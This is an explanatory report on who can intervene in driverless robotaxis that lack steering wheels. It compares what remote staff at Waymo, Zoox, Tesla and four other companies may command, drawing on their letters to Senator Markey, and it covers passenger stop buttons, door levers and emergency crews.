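# Who can stop a driverless car that has no steering wheel? Remote staff, passengers and emergency crews

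## Cars without steering wheels and the people who could intervene

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with nobody in the driver's seat. Most robotaxis on American roads are ordinary cars to which a company has added sensors and computers, and they still have steering wheels and pedals. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox and the carmaker Tesla now also carry members of the public in vehicles that have neither. A passenger who sees trouble coming in one of these vehicles cannot steer or press a brake pedal. Someone else might still be able to intervene, perhaps an employee in another city, a company crew in a van or a police officer on the road. How much any of them can do depends heavily on what is going wrong and how fast.

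### What the driving system does, and what happens when it fails

The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software on board that drive the vehicle without a human driver. Many times a second, sensors measure the surroundings and software identifies lanes, signals, vehicles and people. The software then estimates where the moving ones will be a few seconds later, chooses a path and a speed, and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes. Tesla uses only cameras as sensors, as Axios noted in *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*, while Zoox and Waymo (the robotaxi company of Google's parent, Alphabet) add radar and laser scanners. All of this happens inside the vehicle, and remote staff don't have to approve each movement.

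Engineers and regulators take most of their terms from J3016, a standard published by SAE International, a professional association of engineers. Its current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into six levels, from none at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. The levels depend on who performs the *dynamic driving task*, the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road. Under an earlier edition, SAE International's *J3016* (2016), the task expressly excludes strategic decisions about whether, when and where to travel. So a rider who picks a new destination in the app, or a dispatcher who calls a car back to the depot, changes the trip without driving the car.

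The standard uses *fallback* to mean the response when the driving task cannot go on as before, either because something in the system has failed or because the vehicle is leaving the conditions its makers designed it for. Those conditions are the "operational design domain", which might be one mapped part of a city in fair weather. In fallback, either a person takes over the driving or the vehicle goes to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state for when it cannot or should not continue the trip. The vehicle can reach this state by stopping in its own lane or by making a longer manoeuvre to get out of traffic.

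Level 3 and Level 4 differ in who handles the fallback. SAE International's *Automated driving*, an early summary table, defines a "request to intervene" as a signal telling a human driver to begin or resume driving promptly. A Level 3 car depends on someone answering that request. At Level 4, the automated driving system (ADS) handles the whole driving task and the fallback within its domain; Level 5 has no domain limit. A robotaxi with no steering wheel must therefore be at least Level 4, because no one on board could answer a request to intervene. Those in service today operate only in limited areas, so they are Level 4.

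The fallback starts only when the ADS detects a failure or a boundary, so an ADS that is working properly but misreads the scene will keep driving. In the summer of 2026 Zoox recalled its whole fleet for new software because the vehicles might not detect heavy smoke, especially at active emergencies, according to a Reuters report in the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management. If the sensors miss the smoke, nothing triggers a stop before the vehicle reaches it. Such errors are a large part of the case for having a human who can intervene from outside.

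### Advice from a distance and driving from a distance

SAE's 2021 revision, prepared jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, added the terms *remote assistance* and *remote driving* for help given from elsewhere. An interviewee in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) called them one of the more important changes but thought both were still some way off. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that in remote assistance, a person offers guidance when the automated driving system (ADS) cannot decide what to do, and the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, a person elsewhere takes over the whole driving task, and SAE does not regard that as automated driving.

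In remote assistance, an employee advises the ADS, which continues to drive. For example, a delivery lorry may be standing in a narrow street with its hazard lights on, and the ADS cannot determine whether it is queuing or parked. An employee looks at the camera images and replies that the lorry is parked and that the car may pass it on the left. The ADS still waits for a gap, steers, and brakes for an oncoming cyclist. In remote driving, an employee steers and brakes the car from a desk with a wheel, pedals and screens, for example to bring an empty hire car three streets to a customer's door.

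A slow response or a dropped connection is more dangerous when the remote employee is driving the car than when they are only advising it, though the two arrangements look much alike from the pavement. A car waiting for advice about a lorry in its way sits behind the lorry a while longer. A hire car being driven remotely is left without a driver in the middle of the street and needs an automatic system on board to stop it.

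A *remote stop command*, which lets off-board staff make a vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over without steering it, fits neither definition very well. Press coverage tends to use the term "remote operators", as Carrier Management does for Zoox's staff, which could mean people who can advise the vehicle, stop it or drive it. The difference matters to a passenger in trouble.

### Purpose-built vehicles and converted cars

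In this report, a *purpose-built vehicle* is a driverless vehicle designed without a steering wheel or pedals. Zoox's is pill-shaped and can drive in either direction without turning round, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). Up to four passengers sit in two rows facing each other, in an interior that Engadget compared to a single-carriage tram in *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car*. The vehicle has no driver's seat, and half the seats face backwards.

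Tesla's Cybercab looks more like a small car, and both occupants can watch where they are going. It has two doors, two seats and a large screen, but no steering wheel, gas pedal or mirrors, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026) when the first ones entered service in Austin, Texas, in September.

Waymo instead fits its ADS to existing vehicles. Of the 1,321 it had on the Texas register in mid-November, 874 were Jaguar I-PACE cars and 447 were Ojai vans, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). The driver's seat is empty, and the wheel in front of it turns by itself. Tesla also runs robotaxis of this type, using its Model Y. The distinction between the types depends more on the controls than on the body shape, and the Model Y may soon come in both. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has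 said the company plans a version without a wheel or pedals, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas In First Move Outside Austin* (2026).

The converted cars are still far more numerous. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put Waymo's entire driverless fleet at 4,488 at the end of November. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that the fleet had about 4,000 cars six weeks earlier and that the company wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027.

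Zoox has a much smaller fleet. It had 105 vehicles in the summer, when a federal exemption cleared the way for it to charge fares. The fleet may have grown since then, as Zoox has begun running in Santa Monica for employees and their friends and families, and an updated model was due to come off the production line before the end of the year.

The Cybercab is harder to count. Texas had 45 on its register at the September launch. By 27 November there were 1,107, including 285 that Tesla had added in a single day, according to *285 Cybercab en un jour*, a daily reading of the register by the French enthusiast site Tesla Mag. But registration only means that an authorised operator may run the vehicle in automated mode, so a registered Cybercab may not be in use. Tesla's last figure for Cybercabs in operation was "over 300" in Austin in October, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *特斯拉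 Cybercab 得州注册量突破 1000 辆，感恩节单日注册 285 辆创纪录*. That was before service began in Dallas on 19 November.

If the register is taken at face value, Zoox and Tesla have about 1,200 vehicles without a steering wheel, compared with about 5,200 converted cars (Waymo's fleet plus the 734 Model Ys that Tesla has registered in Texas). The number of vehicles without a steering wheel that carry riders on a given day is probably much lower.

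### The people within reach

Passengers are the nearest people who could intervene. They are customers, and the car is designed to run without their help, so a robotaxi may carry someone who is asleep or drunk, or who has never held a licence. They have no driving controls, but they can request a stop. The Cybercab has a stop button that makes the vehicle pull over when it is safe and connects the rider to Tesla's support staff, according to International Business Times' *Tesla Starts Paid Cybercab Rides in Austin*. Unlike a brake pedal, the button leaves the ADS to choose when and where to stop.

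Remote staff, who may be hundreds of miles away, see the scene through the vehicle's own cameras. Each company equips them differently. They may also get information from people at the scene. Engadget reported that the updated Zoox vehicle has a speaker and microphone on the door that let firefighters or police talk to the company's support line.

Companies also have field crews who travel to a vehicle to restart it, tow it or drive it away. A crew member can get behind the wheel of a stranded Jaguar but needs some other way to move a Zoox or a Cybercab. Ownership may complicate this further. IT之家 noted that Tesla has invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for private use, with the first deliveries due in December, and has deleted from its guide for emergency crews the statement that it owns every robotaxi. It is not obvious whose crew would come out for a privately owned car that has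 stopped across a junction.

The last group is the police, firefighters, other drivers and bystanders who happen to be there, and they may know very little about the vehicle. Texas now requires companies to draw up emergency plans with local law enforcement, as Texas Public Radio reported in *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), which should help police officers but may not help bystanders. A robotaxi is supposed to obey an officer's hand signals as an ordinary driver would, but the right signal isn't always enough. One Waymo vehicle followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo recalled its software over the problem, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

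### Three kinds of incident

How much these people can do depends most on how long an incident lasts. Whether they have seconds or minutes to intervene matters more than whether the cause was a bad sensor, a bad map or a child running into the road.

In an *imminent collision*, contact follows within a few seconds unless someone or something brakes or steers. In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies opened investigations. In an incident this short, stopping the car almost always depends on the ADS, because a person elsewhere would have to notice the danger, decide what to do and send a command before contact. The missing steering wheel makes little difference here, since Waymo's cars have one but nobody sits behind it.

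A *continuing hazard* is unsafe driving, or an unsafe situation after a crash, that lasts long enough for a person to notice and act. Waymo's second November recall concerned vehicles that might enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The company reported no collisions or injuries, but California barred its cars from the state's freeways after several entered active construction zones. If a car drives along a closed lane for a minute, a passenger has time to press a button and a remote employee has time to send a stop command. Someone may be able to intervene in such cases, but they have to be watching or get a call, understand what they are seeing, and have a command that the vehicle will carry out.

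A *stopped-vehicle hazard* is danger created by a vehicle standing where it should not, such as in a traffic lane or at a fire scene. The familiar example is robotaxis that freeze at busy intersections, which Carrier Management lists among the problems that have raised public concern. The car has already stopped, so the problem is getting it to move. There may be many minutes in which to act, which favours remote staff and field crews. The missing steering wheel matters most in these cases, because it rules out the simplest remedy, having a competent adult get in and drive the car away.

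The Austin school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo vehicles around school buses, Khaleej Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street. Anyone watching would have seen the car stop as it should, and would then have had a second or two to realise that it had moved off too soon.

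An intervention can also turn one kind of incident into another. Suppose a remote employee sees a robotaxi in a closed freeway lane and orders it to stop at once. The unsafe driving ends, but the car is now stationary in the path of construction lorries, perhaps with passengers inside who are unsure whether to get out. The vehicle may well have reached a minimal risk condition as SAE defines it. Whether the people in it are safer depends on where it stopped and how soon someone can move it.

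## What remote staff can command

A remote employee who sees a robotaxi driving along a closed freeway lane needs a command to stop it, but it is hard to find out which companies provide one. Much of the public evidence comes from one exchange of letters. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to seven American companies (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He complained that they had disclosed little about how often remote staff step in, except where state law required it, and asked each company 14 questions about what these employees may do, where they work and how quickly they respond.

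All seven companies replied to Markey by the end of March. A lawyer or policy manager signed six of the letters, and Waymo's head of operations signed the other. Each company withheld part of what he had asked for. The letters are still useful as commitments, because a company that tells a senator its staff cannot steer would have trouble explaining later that they can.

### From the vehicle's request to the answer

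*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the company's reply to a senator, says Aurora's staff can give its driverless trucks only information or advice. They do so when a truck sends a "trigger". AVSC (2023), a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group within SAE, uses the same word for circumstances the automated driving system cannot handle. The vehicle can then go to a minimal risk condition or request help.

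According to Waymo's letter, the ADS can send a request to remote staff when an obstacle blocks the car's lane. It may do so even when it could confidently carry on, because Waymo treats the extra opinion as a safeguard. Software then looks for a free agent with a certificate for that type of request. Simple requests include checking whether the rider has left or whether the seats are dirty. Finding a path around an obstacle takes more training, and agents can open only the tools for which they have passed a test.

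While the agent looks at the scene and enters an answer, such as a suggested path, the ADS keeps driving. Waymo says the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of requests by itself before an agent has answered. If an answer arrives, the ADS checks it against current sensor data and can follow, delay or reject it.

In one video published by Waymo, the car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did. After handling a request, an agent returns to a pool and takes the next one from any vehicle. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the arrangement to phoning a friend.

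Vehicles from Motional, another robotaxi developer, come to a safe stop before requesting help. The vehicle then sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan. An agent can approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. If that doesn't resolve the problem, the vehicle stays where it is, and Motional's letter mentions sending field staff.

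Waymo said the average time between a request and the delivery of advice was "a matter of seconds". The agent's reading, thinking and typing take up most of that time, and only a small part is *latency*, the time information takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote person. Waymo gave a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. At those speeds, a message and its reply spend half a second or less in transit.

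That delay rules out remote assistance in an imminent collision. Waymo wrote that its requests for assistance "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance". BSI (2023), from Britain's national standards body, also excludes fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from its definition of remote assistance.

Remote staff sometimes don't answer. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if a specialist fails to respond for any reason, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Waymo, Motional, Nuro (which develops driverless technology for carmakers and transport companies) and Zoox all told Markey that their vehicles can stop safely or pull over if they lose the connection. Markey's staff took this as a sign that the vehicles depend on timely advice. The companies would say it shows the opposite, since by their account the vehicles need advice to finish some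 trips but can stop without it. But a vehicle can pull over only where there is room, and one that stops in a traffic lane because nobody answered is a hazard.

### Whether anyone is watching

Waymo's agents do not watch the cars from a control room, waiting to step in when something looks wrong. The company told Markey that they are "not passively monitoring a vehicle or group of vehicles", and it objected to his comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight for its whole duration.

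Waymo has too few remote agents to watch all its cars at once. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, or fewer if parked and charging cars are excluded. The figures date from February, when Waymo served six cities. By August it served 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and its fleet has since grown by about half.

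Tesla's operators also wait for help requests. They monitor a queue and, according to Tesla's letter, "do not connect to vehicles at will". Software assigns them to a vehicle after the ADS or a rider has requested help. A passenger who notices something wrong can therefore at least request help and talk to an employee over two-way audio.

Zoox's position is less clear. In its letter, the company wrote that its remote team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", but also that its staff, whom it calls tacticians, are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request. Perhaps someone tracks where the vehicles are and whether they are moving, without following the driving. Zoox tracks how busy its tacticians are and takes robotaxis out of service if there are too few people to answer requests.

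Nuro's letter said that remote staff help when a vehicle is uncertain, but also that they "supervise vehicles". The letter from May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and ride services, mentioned sessions that its team "initiates", although the team mostly approves choices the vehicle has proposed. Neither letter makes clear whether anyone watches a vehicle that has not requested help.

An ADS that has misread the scene will not send a request, so remote staff who wait for one have no reason to look at the vehicle until it hits something, a rider calls or a police officer rings the support line. Waymo designed its collision alerts to reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, and the ADS pulls over when it detects a collision, whether or not a person has confirmed it.

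When a rider fails to get out, remote staff act first. They speak through the car's speakers and check the interior cameras, and company rules often require them to call 911 if the rider does not respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). They cannot shake a passenger awake as a taxi driver could. One Waymo passenger in Los Angeles woke to find firefighters at the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. Austin recorded 99 such 911 calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3% led to a hospital trip. If the remote employee cannot tell from the camera whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack.

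Some remote staff have even less information. Motional's agents see only through the exterior cameras and have no access to the cabin's cameras or sound.

### Ordering a vehicle to stop

Of the seven companies, only Motional told Markey that its staff can direct a vehicle to stop. An agent may do this "in limited circumstances", such as at an emergency scene or an unusual event on the road, while staff assess the situation. The agent only sends the command, and the ADS carries out the manoeuvre. Motional did not say whether the vehicle must request help before an agent can send the command. It also gave no top speed, though it noted that most sessions take place with the vehicle stationary or moving very slowly.

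The other six companies did not mention a stop command in their letters. They may still have one, because Markey did not ask about stopping in any of his 14 questions. Zoox probably has one, since a federal condition requires its staff to be ready to stop each vehicle. Tesla introduced its list of remote commands with "such as", so the list may be incomplete. It includes changing the destination or a point along the route, which an operator could conceivably use to end a trip early, although the ADS would still have to drive to the new stopping place.

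May Mobility comes closest to ruling out a remote command to stop. Its remote staff have no direct access to the controls for speed, braking or steering, and the company described them as "incapable of overriding the vehicle". They might still be able to suggest a stop, but the automated driving system can reject, adjust or delay their suggestions. Similarly, Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion from remote staff only if and when the driving system finds a safe way to do so.

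In the closed freeway lane, it matters a good deal whether the ADS must obey a stop command or can decline it. An ADS that has failed to recognise the closure treats the lane as open and may have no reason to pull over. A useful stop command would have to work even when the ADS has not identified a danger, while still letting it choose a spot where the car behind won't hit it. None of the letters describes a command in those terms.

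### Moving a vehicle that has stopped

Remote staff have more options once a vehicle has stopped. Waymo has developed a tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a high-speed road and needs to get fully out of the traffic lane. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. At that speed, it covers ten metres in about 11 seconds, which could be far quicker than waiting for a tow truck.

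As of 17 February, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) notes that only the company's Event Response Team may do so. The team's members all work in the United States, and they also respond to collisions, talk to riders and police, collect data for regulators and arrange towing.

Waymo maintains that nobody can start driving its cars remotely. The 2 mph nudge is slightly at odds with this claim, because the car moves when a remote agent decides it should. But the agent has no continuous control over the car, and Waymo intends the nudge for one narrow situation.

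Tesla gives its operators much more control. They can nudge a car forwards or backwards at low speed, change its path, restart its systems, and lock or unlock the doors. If all of this fails, they may take direct control, which SAE defines as remote driving. Tesla calls this a last resort for rare cases and argues that it lets operators move a badly placed vehicle out of the way without waiting for emergency crews or Tesla's field staff.

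An operator can take over only at 2 mph or less and cannot go faster than 10 mph. Elsewhere in the same letter, Tesla wrote that direct input starts "only from a stationary position", and it did not explain the discrepancy. The system must also verify the connection quality and the vehicle's health before it accepts commands. Tesla made even driving at up to 10 mph conditional on the ADS granting access, so an operator apparently cannot override the system to take control.

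Because of these limits, Tesla's staff cannot use remote driving to stop a moving car, but it could be very useful for getting a stopped one out of the way, especially a Cybercab. Tesla did not mention the Cybercab in its letter, which it wrote six months before the vehicle entered service.

### The seven companies compared

Some of the latency figures in the table come from the companies' later correspondence with Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, who published the figures in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). "Not mentioned" means that the company's letter contains nothing on the point.

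| Company | What remote staff may do | Remote stop command | Watching or waiting | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice to driverless lorries | Not mentioned | Wait for a trigger from the truck | No figure |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own | Not mentioned; staff cannot override the ADS | Unclear | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
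| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | Yes, in limited circumstances | Respond to requests; watching not mentioned | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | Not mentioned | Help an uncertain vehicle; also "supervise" | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge, restart systems, work the door locks; drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not mentioned | Wait for a request from the ADS or a rider | No figure |
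| Waymo | Advise and suggest paths; a US team can nudge a stopped car at 2 mph | Not mentioned | Wait for a request; no continuous monitoring | Median 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Not mentioned | Team "monitors" the fleet; tacticians wait for a request | Worst case 333 ms |

Markey's report treats the differences in latency between companies as a safety problem. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and it criticizes the fact that each company has in effect set its own limit. But it also acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote *assistance* dangerous. Six of the seven companies say that their staff do not drive, and an extra tenth of a second matters little when an answer takes several seconds anyway. Tesla's latency would be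 the most useful figure because its operators can drive, but Tesla did not supply it.

The report also singles out Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, which became public at a Senate hearing in February, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. About half of Waymo's agents work there, and they hold Philippine driving licences rather than American ones. No other company in the inquiry uses overseas staff.

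Waymo replied that network distance matters more than physical distance, and that its two American sites have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's staff countered that latency from the Philippines is two-thirds higher. Both are correct, but the licences seem to matter more. Agents interpret scenes that the ADS found ambiguous, and the right interpretation may depend on American traffic law. Waymo says that it trains the overseas agents in local road rules and gives the most complex tasks to its American team.

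### Bad advice

All the companies assured Markey that their automated driving systems would not follow unsafe advice from remote employees. Motional's vehicles will not proceed if there is an object in the planned path. Zoox wrote that even if a tactician sees an outdated picture, the robotaxi will not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo validates in every software release that its system refuses unsafe advice.

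This is believable for one kind of error. When an agent suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the ADS can detect the cyclist and wait. But a vehicle may send a request because it has detected everything in front of it and cannot interpret the scene. In the earlier example, the agent might wrongly answer that the delivery lorry is parked. If the lane to the left is clear, the sensors would detect nothing that contradicts the answer. The same applies to any request about a traffic rule or someone's intentions.

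Markey's staff cited a case in which a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote employee. The companies' assurance doesn't cover this kind of mistake well. None of them gave figures on how often their vehicles reject advice or accept advice that turns out to be wrong.

In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's remote-assistance programme and spent several days at one of its centres watching training and daily operations. The auditors examined whether the work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving, and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the AVSC's best practice. Waymo believes it was the first company to undergo such an audit.

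The audit supports Waymo's claim that its agents advise and do not drive, but it is less informative about the quality of their advice. Waymo said the audit covered safety processes, training and cybersecurity. It did not mention any measurement of how often agents answer correctly, or say whether the auditors had looked at the 2 mph nudge. The standard also comes from the industry itself, and Aurora told Markey that it had "led the charge" within the consortium to define remote assistance. A later best practice, AVSC (2026), covers the training of remote assistants and the human factors that affect their performance, but the consortium published it in August, after the audit.

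Tired people give worse answers, and the companies set different work schedules. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week. May Mobility's staff work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes at the desk. Tesla's staff spend about seven and a half hours in the seat and work no more than five days in a row. An Aurora specialist may have long quiet stretches between triggers, but these can also make it hard to stay attentive.

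### How often people step in

Markey asked how many remote sessions there are per mile or per trip, and in what share of them a person's input changes what the vehicle does. All seven companies refused to tell him. Aurora replied that the frequency "varies", May Mobility warned that numbers from different companies would not be comparable, and Tesla left the question out of its letter.

Waymo gave the fullest defence for withholding its number of requests for remote help. It argued that a raw count is "not material" to judging the automated driving system (ADS), because the ADS resolves most requests before anyone answers. It added that requests per mile have fallen over time and that the details would help competitors. The first argument is a fair objection to publishing a raw count on its own. But Markey had already allowed for it by also asking for the share of sessions in which human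 input changed the driving plan, and Waymo withheld that too.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, suspects that companies keep the numbers private because publishing them would show "how not-capable these systems really are". She made the comment to Wired, and Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* repeated it. The published evidence can't confirm or refute her claim.

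Waymo's staffing figures give a high upper limit on how much help its cars receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or at most about one minute and 46 seconds for each of the 400,000 weekly rides. If an answer took ten seconds, the staff could in principle handle ten requests per ride. The real number is probably far lower, since the same people also deal with crashes, sleeping riders and dirty seats, but the figures don't show whether a typical ride involves one piece of human advice or none.

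In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The share is now about 6%, which the company credits to better lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres. This suggests that its vehicles have become much better at getting round such obstacles, but these percentages don't show whether the total amount of remote help rose or fell.

When the report came out on 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to investigate the companies' practices. He also promised a bill to set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, and for latency and reporting. The concern is bipartisan, as Republican congressman Buddy Carter had asked the Transportation Department in February to look into Waymo's use of staff in the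 Philippines.

More has come out since then through crash reports, which companies must file with NHTSA. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, Tesla was the only company redacting the entire description of every crash until it released all 17 descriptions in the spring. Electrek judged that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes.

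Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, an employee on board asked for help, and the operator took over, sped up and drove over a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026, an operator hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Neither car carried passengers, and both had a safety monitor behind the wheel.

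A third case followed in July. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that Tesla had formally classified a Model Y crash as a remote operator collision. This appears to be the crash described in the German report *Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026), in which an operator steered a Model Y into a tree stump, causing little damage. According to the German report, Tesla had never before named a human operator as the cause of a crash.

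The January crash happened within the 10 mph limit that Tesla later described to Markey. A low limit makes a collision less harmful, but it doesn't help an operator judge through a camera where the kerb is. If a Cybercab has stopped across a junction, its passenger is probably still better off being moved slowly by an operator who may clip a barrier than staying there.

In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) had counted five interventions by remote operators in the crash reports by late November, and argued that they call the company's claim to Level 4 into question. The count alone can't show this, because a Level 4 vehicle has to reach a safe stop by itself, but a person may drive it away afterwards without changing its level. The claim would be in doubt if the cars had needed a person to reach safety. The count also doesn't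 show how often Tesla's operators drive, because the reports leave out every time an operator moved a car without hitting anything.

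## What people at the vehicle can do

A Cybercab passenger who wants to get out early can touch Pull Over on the screen, make the same request in the phone app, or press a STOP button in the ceiling between the dome lights. All three send a request to the automated driving system (ADS). According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), the vehicle then pulls over "as soon as safely possible", which may take longer on a highway. The STOP button also ends the ride and calls support.

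### After the passenger presses the button

Pressing STOP gives the ADS a new destination but does not apply the brakes directly. The ADS picks a safe place at the side of the road, waits for a gap if it has to change lanes, steers to the kerb and controls how hard the vehicle brakes. If it has misclassified a closed freeway lane as open, it will plan the stop as if that lane were open.

A passenger in a human-driven taxi can't brake either, and the driver chooses where to stop. But the passenger can explain why they want to stop, and the driver can look again, for instance if the passenger has spotted a child behind a parked van. The button signals to the ADS only that someone wants to stop. A Tesla employee may come on the line shortly afterwards and may look through the cabin camera, but Tesla told Markey that its operators can't take over a car moving faster than 2 mph.

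Tesla's rider guide is inconsistent about when to press STOP. One page reserves the button for emergencies, and another offers it for situations that are "not immediately dangerous". In an emergency, Tesla wants passengers to call 911 before contacting support.

A Zoox passenger can ask an employee to stop the vehicle. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) lists a touchscreen next to each seat, an Emergency Call Button above each row and an emergency door handle beside each row. The employee who answers should be able to act on what the passenger describes. NHTSA (2025) let Zoox carry the public in a demonstration fleet but required a trained remote assistant to be ready at all times to make each vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over. Talking to an employee takes longer than pressing a button, but the employee can consider why the passenger wants to stop, which is information the ADS never receives.

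### Pulling the door lever

As a last resort, passengers in a Tesla Cybercab can pull the door lever firmly all the way up, which releases the latch mechanically. When a door opens this way, the Cybercab ends the trip and stops in its lane. A light pull does not stop the ride. Tesla provides this option for passengers who are in imminent danger, or whose ride continues after they have asked it to pull over.

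The lever is the closest thing the Cybercab has to a passenger brake. It releases the door latch mechanically, but the car still has to detect the open door and apply the brakes. At high speed the car may pull over instead of stopping at once, so software presumably chooses between the two. If that software has frozen, the passenger could be left beside an open door in a moving car.

Unfastening a seat belt may also end the ride. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), which is for police and firefighters, says that the car should stop driving itself and park if a passenger's belt comes undone or a door stays open. The rider guide says only that the car might pull over or cancel the ride if passengers misuse their belts. Unfastening a belt would be a poor way to stop the car, because the passenger would be unbelted while it braked.

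### What disappears with the wheel and pedals

Someone in the back seat of a Waymo Jaguar cannot reach the steering wheel, and climbing into the driver's seat would not help much. According to Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), the gear selector and parking brake do not respond while the automated driving system (ADS) is engaged, and the start-stop button will not turn the car off. The "disengage" buttons on the steering wheel only start a call with Waymo's staff, who must authorise manual mode before anyone can drive. The guide doesn't explain what the brake pedal does in the meantime, so pressing it might have some effect. It also doesn't cover how passengers can end a trip, since Waymo wrote it for emergency crews.

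A passenger who switches from a Waymo to a Zoox gives up very little control. Switching from a human-driven car means giving up more, because a front-seat passenger there can grab the wheel if the driver faints. A robotaxi has to handle the equivalent failure itself, and Waymo has fitted its Jaguars with backups for the sensors, computers, steering and brakes.

Police officers and company crews lose more when a car has no manual controls. Waymo's remote staff can talk an officer through taking manual control of a Jaguar that is blocking a junction, so the officer can drive it to the kerb. Zoox left out the brake pedal because it designed its vehicle "never to be operated by a human driver", according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*. NHTSA (2026) accepted the omission in July, and Funk and O'Neil (2026), in *Some robotaxis approved to operate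 without steering wheels*, reported that the pedal requirement could eventually be dropped.

Tesla has apparently put a substitute for a steering wheel on the Cybercab's touchscreen. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* describes a panel that seems to work like a mobile driving game, with a joystick for moving and steering and buttons for stopping and sounding the horn. Two riders who found the panel could not make the car move. They were trying to drive the car, not stop it in an emergency, so their failure doesn't show how well the STOP button works. Emergency crews are supposed to get access to the controls by calling Tesla and showing a badge.

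A few Cybercabs, which Tesla uses for testing, do have a steering wheel and pedals. Tesla's emergency guide advises crews who come across one of these cars to call the company first.

### Whether passengers should have a brake

The case for a passenger brake is that nearly everything passengers can do now depends on the ADS or a phone connection, so they need a control that still works if the ADS fails. Tesla evidently thinks a request to pull over can fail, because its instructions for the door lever cover that situation. A brake that bypassed the software would be most useful when a hazard continues for some time. For example, if the car is driving along a closed lane, a passenger may have a minute to realise that something is wrong. The brake would rarely help in an imminent collision, because few passengers would react in time, and it would not help if the car had already stopped in a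 bad place.

The argument against a passenger stop button is that people may misuse it. Tesla warns that a passenger who ends a trip the wrong way could cause a crash and be badly hurt or killed. Some passengers are drunk or half asleep, and others would press the button as a joke. Under the 2025 federal letter, Zoox could also carry children aged eight or older if an adult came with them. A passenger who panics during a tight merge that the ADS is handling well could stop the car in a freeway lane, where the driver behind might hit it.

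Braking is also hard to separate from steering, because a car that slows down on a bend must be steered until it stops. If the ADS does the steering, the brake still partly depends on it. If the ADS has failed, the car needs a second system that can at least hold its lane, which adds cost and another component that can fail.

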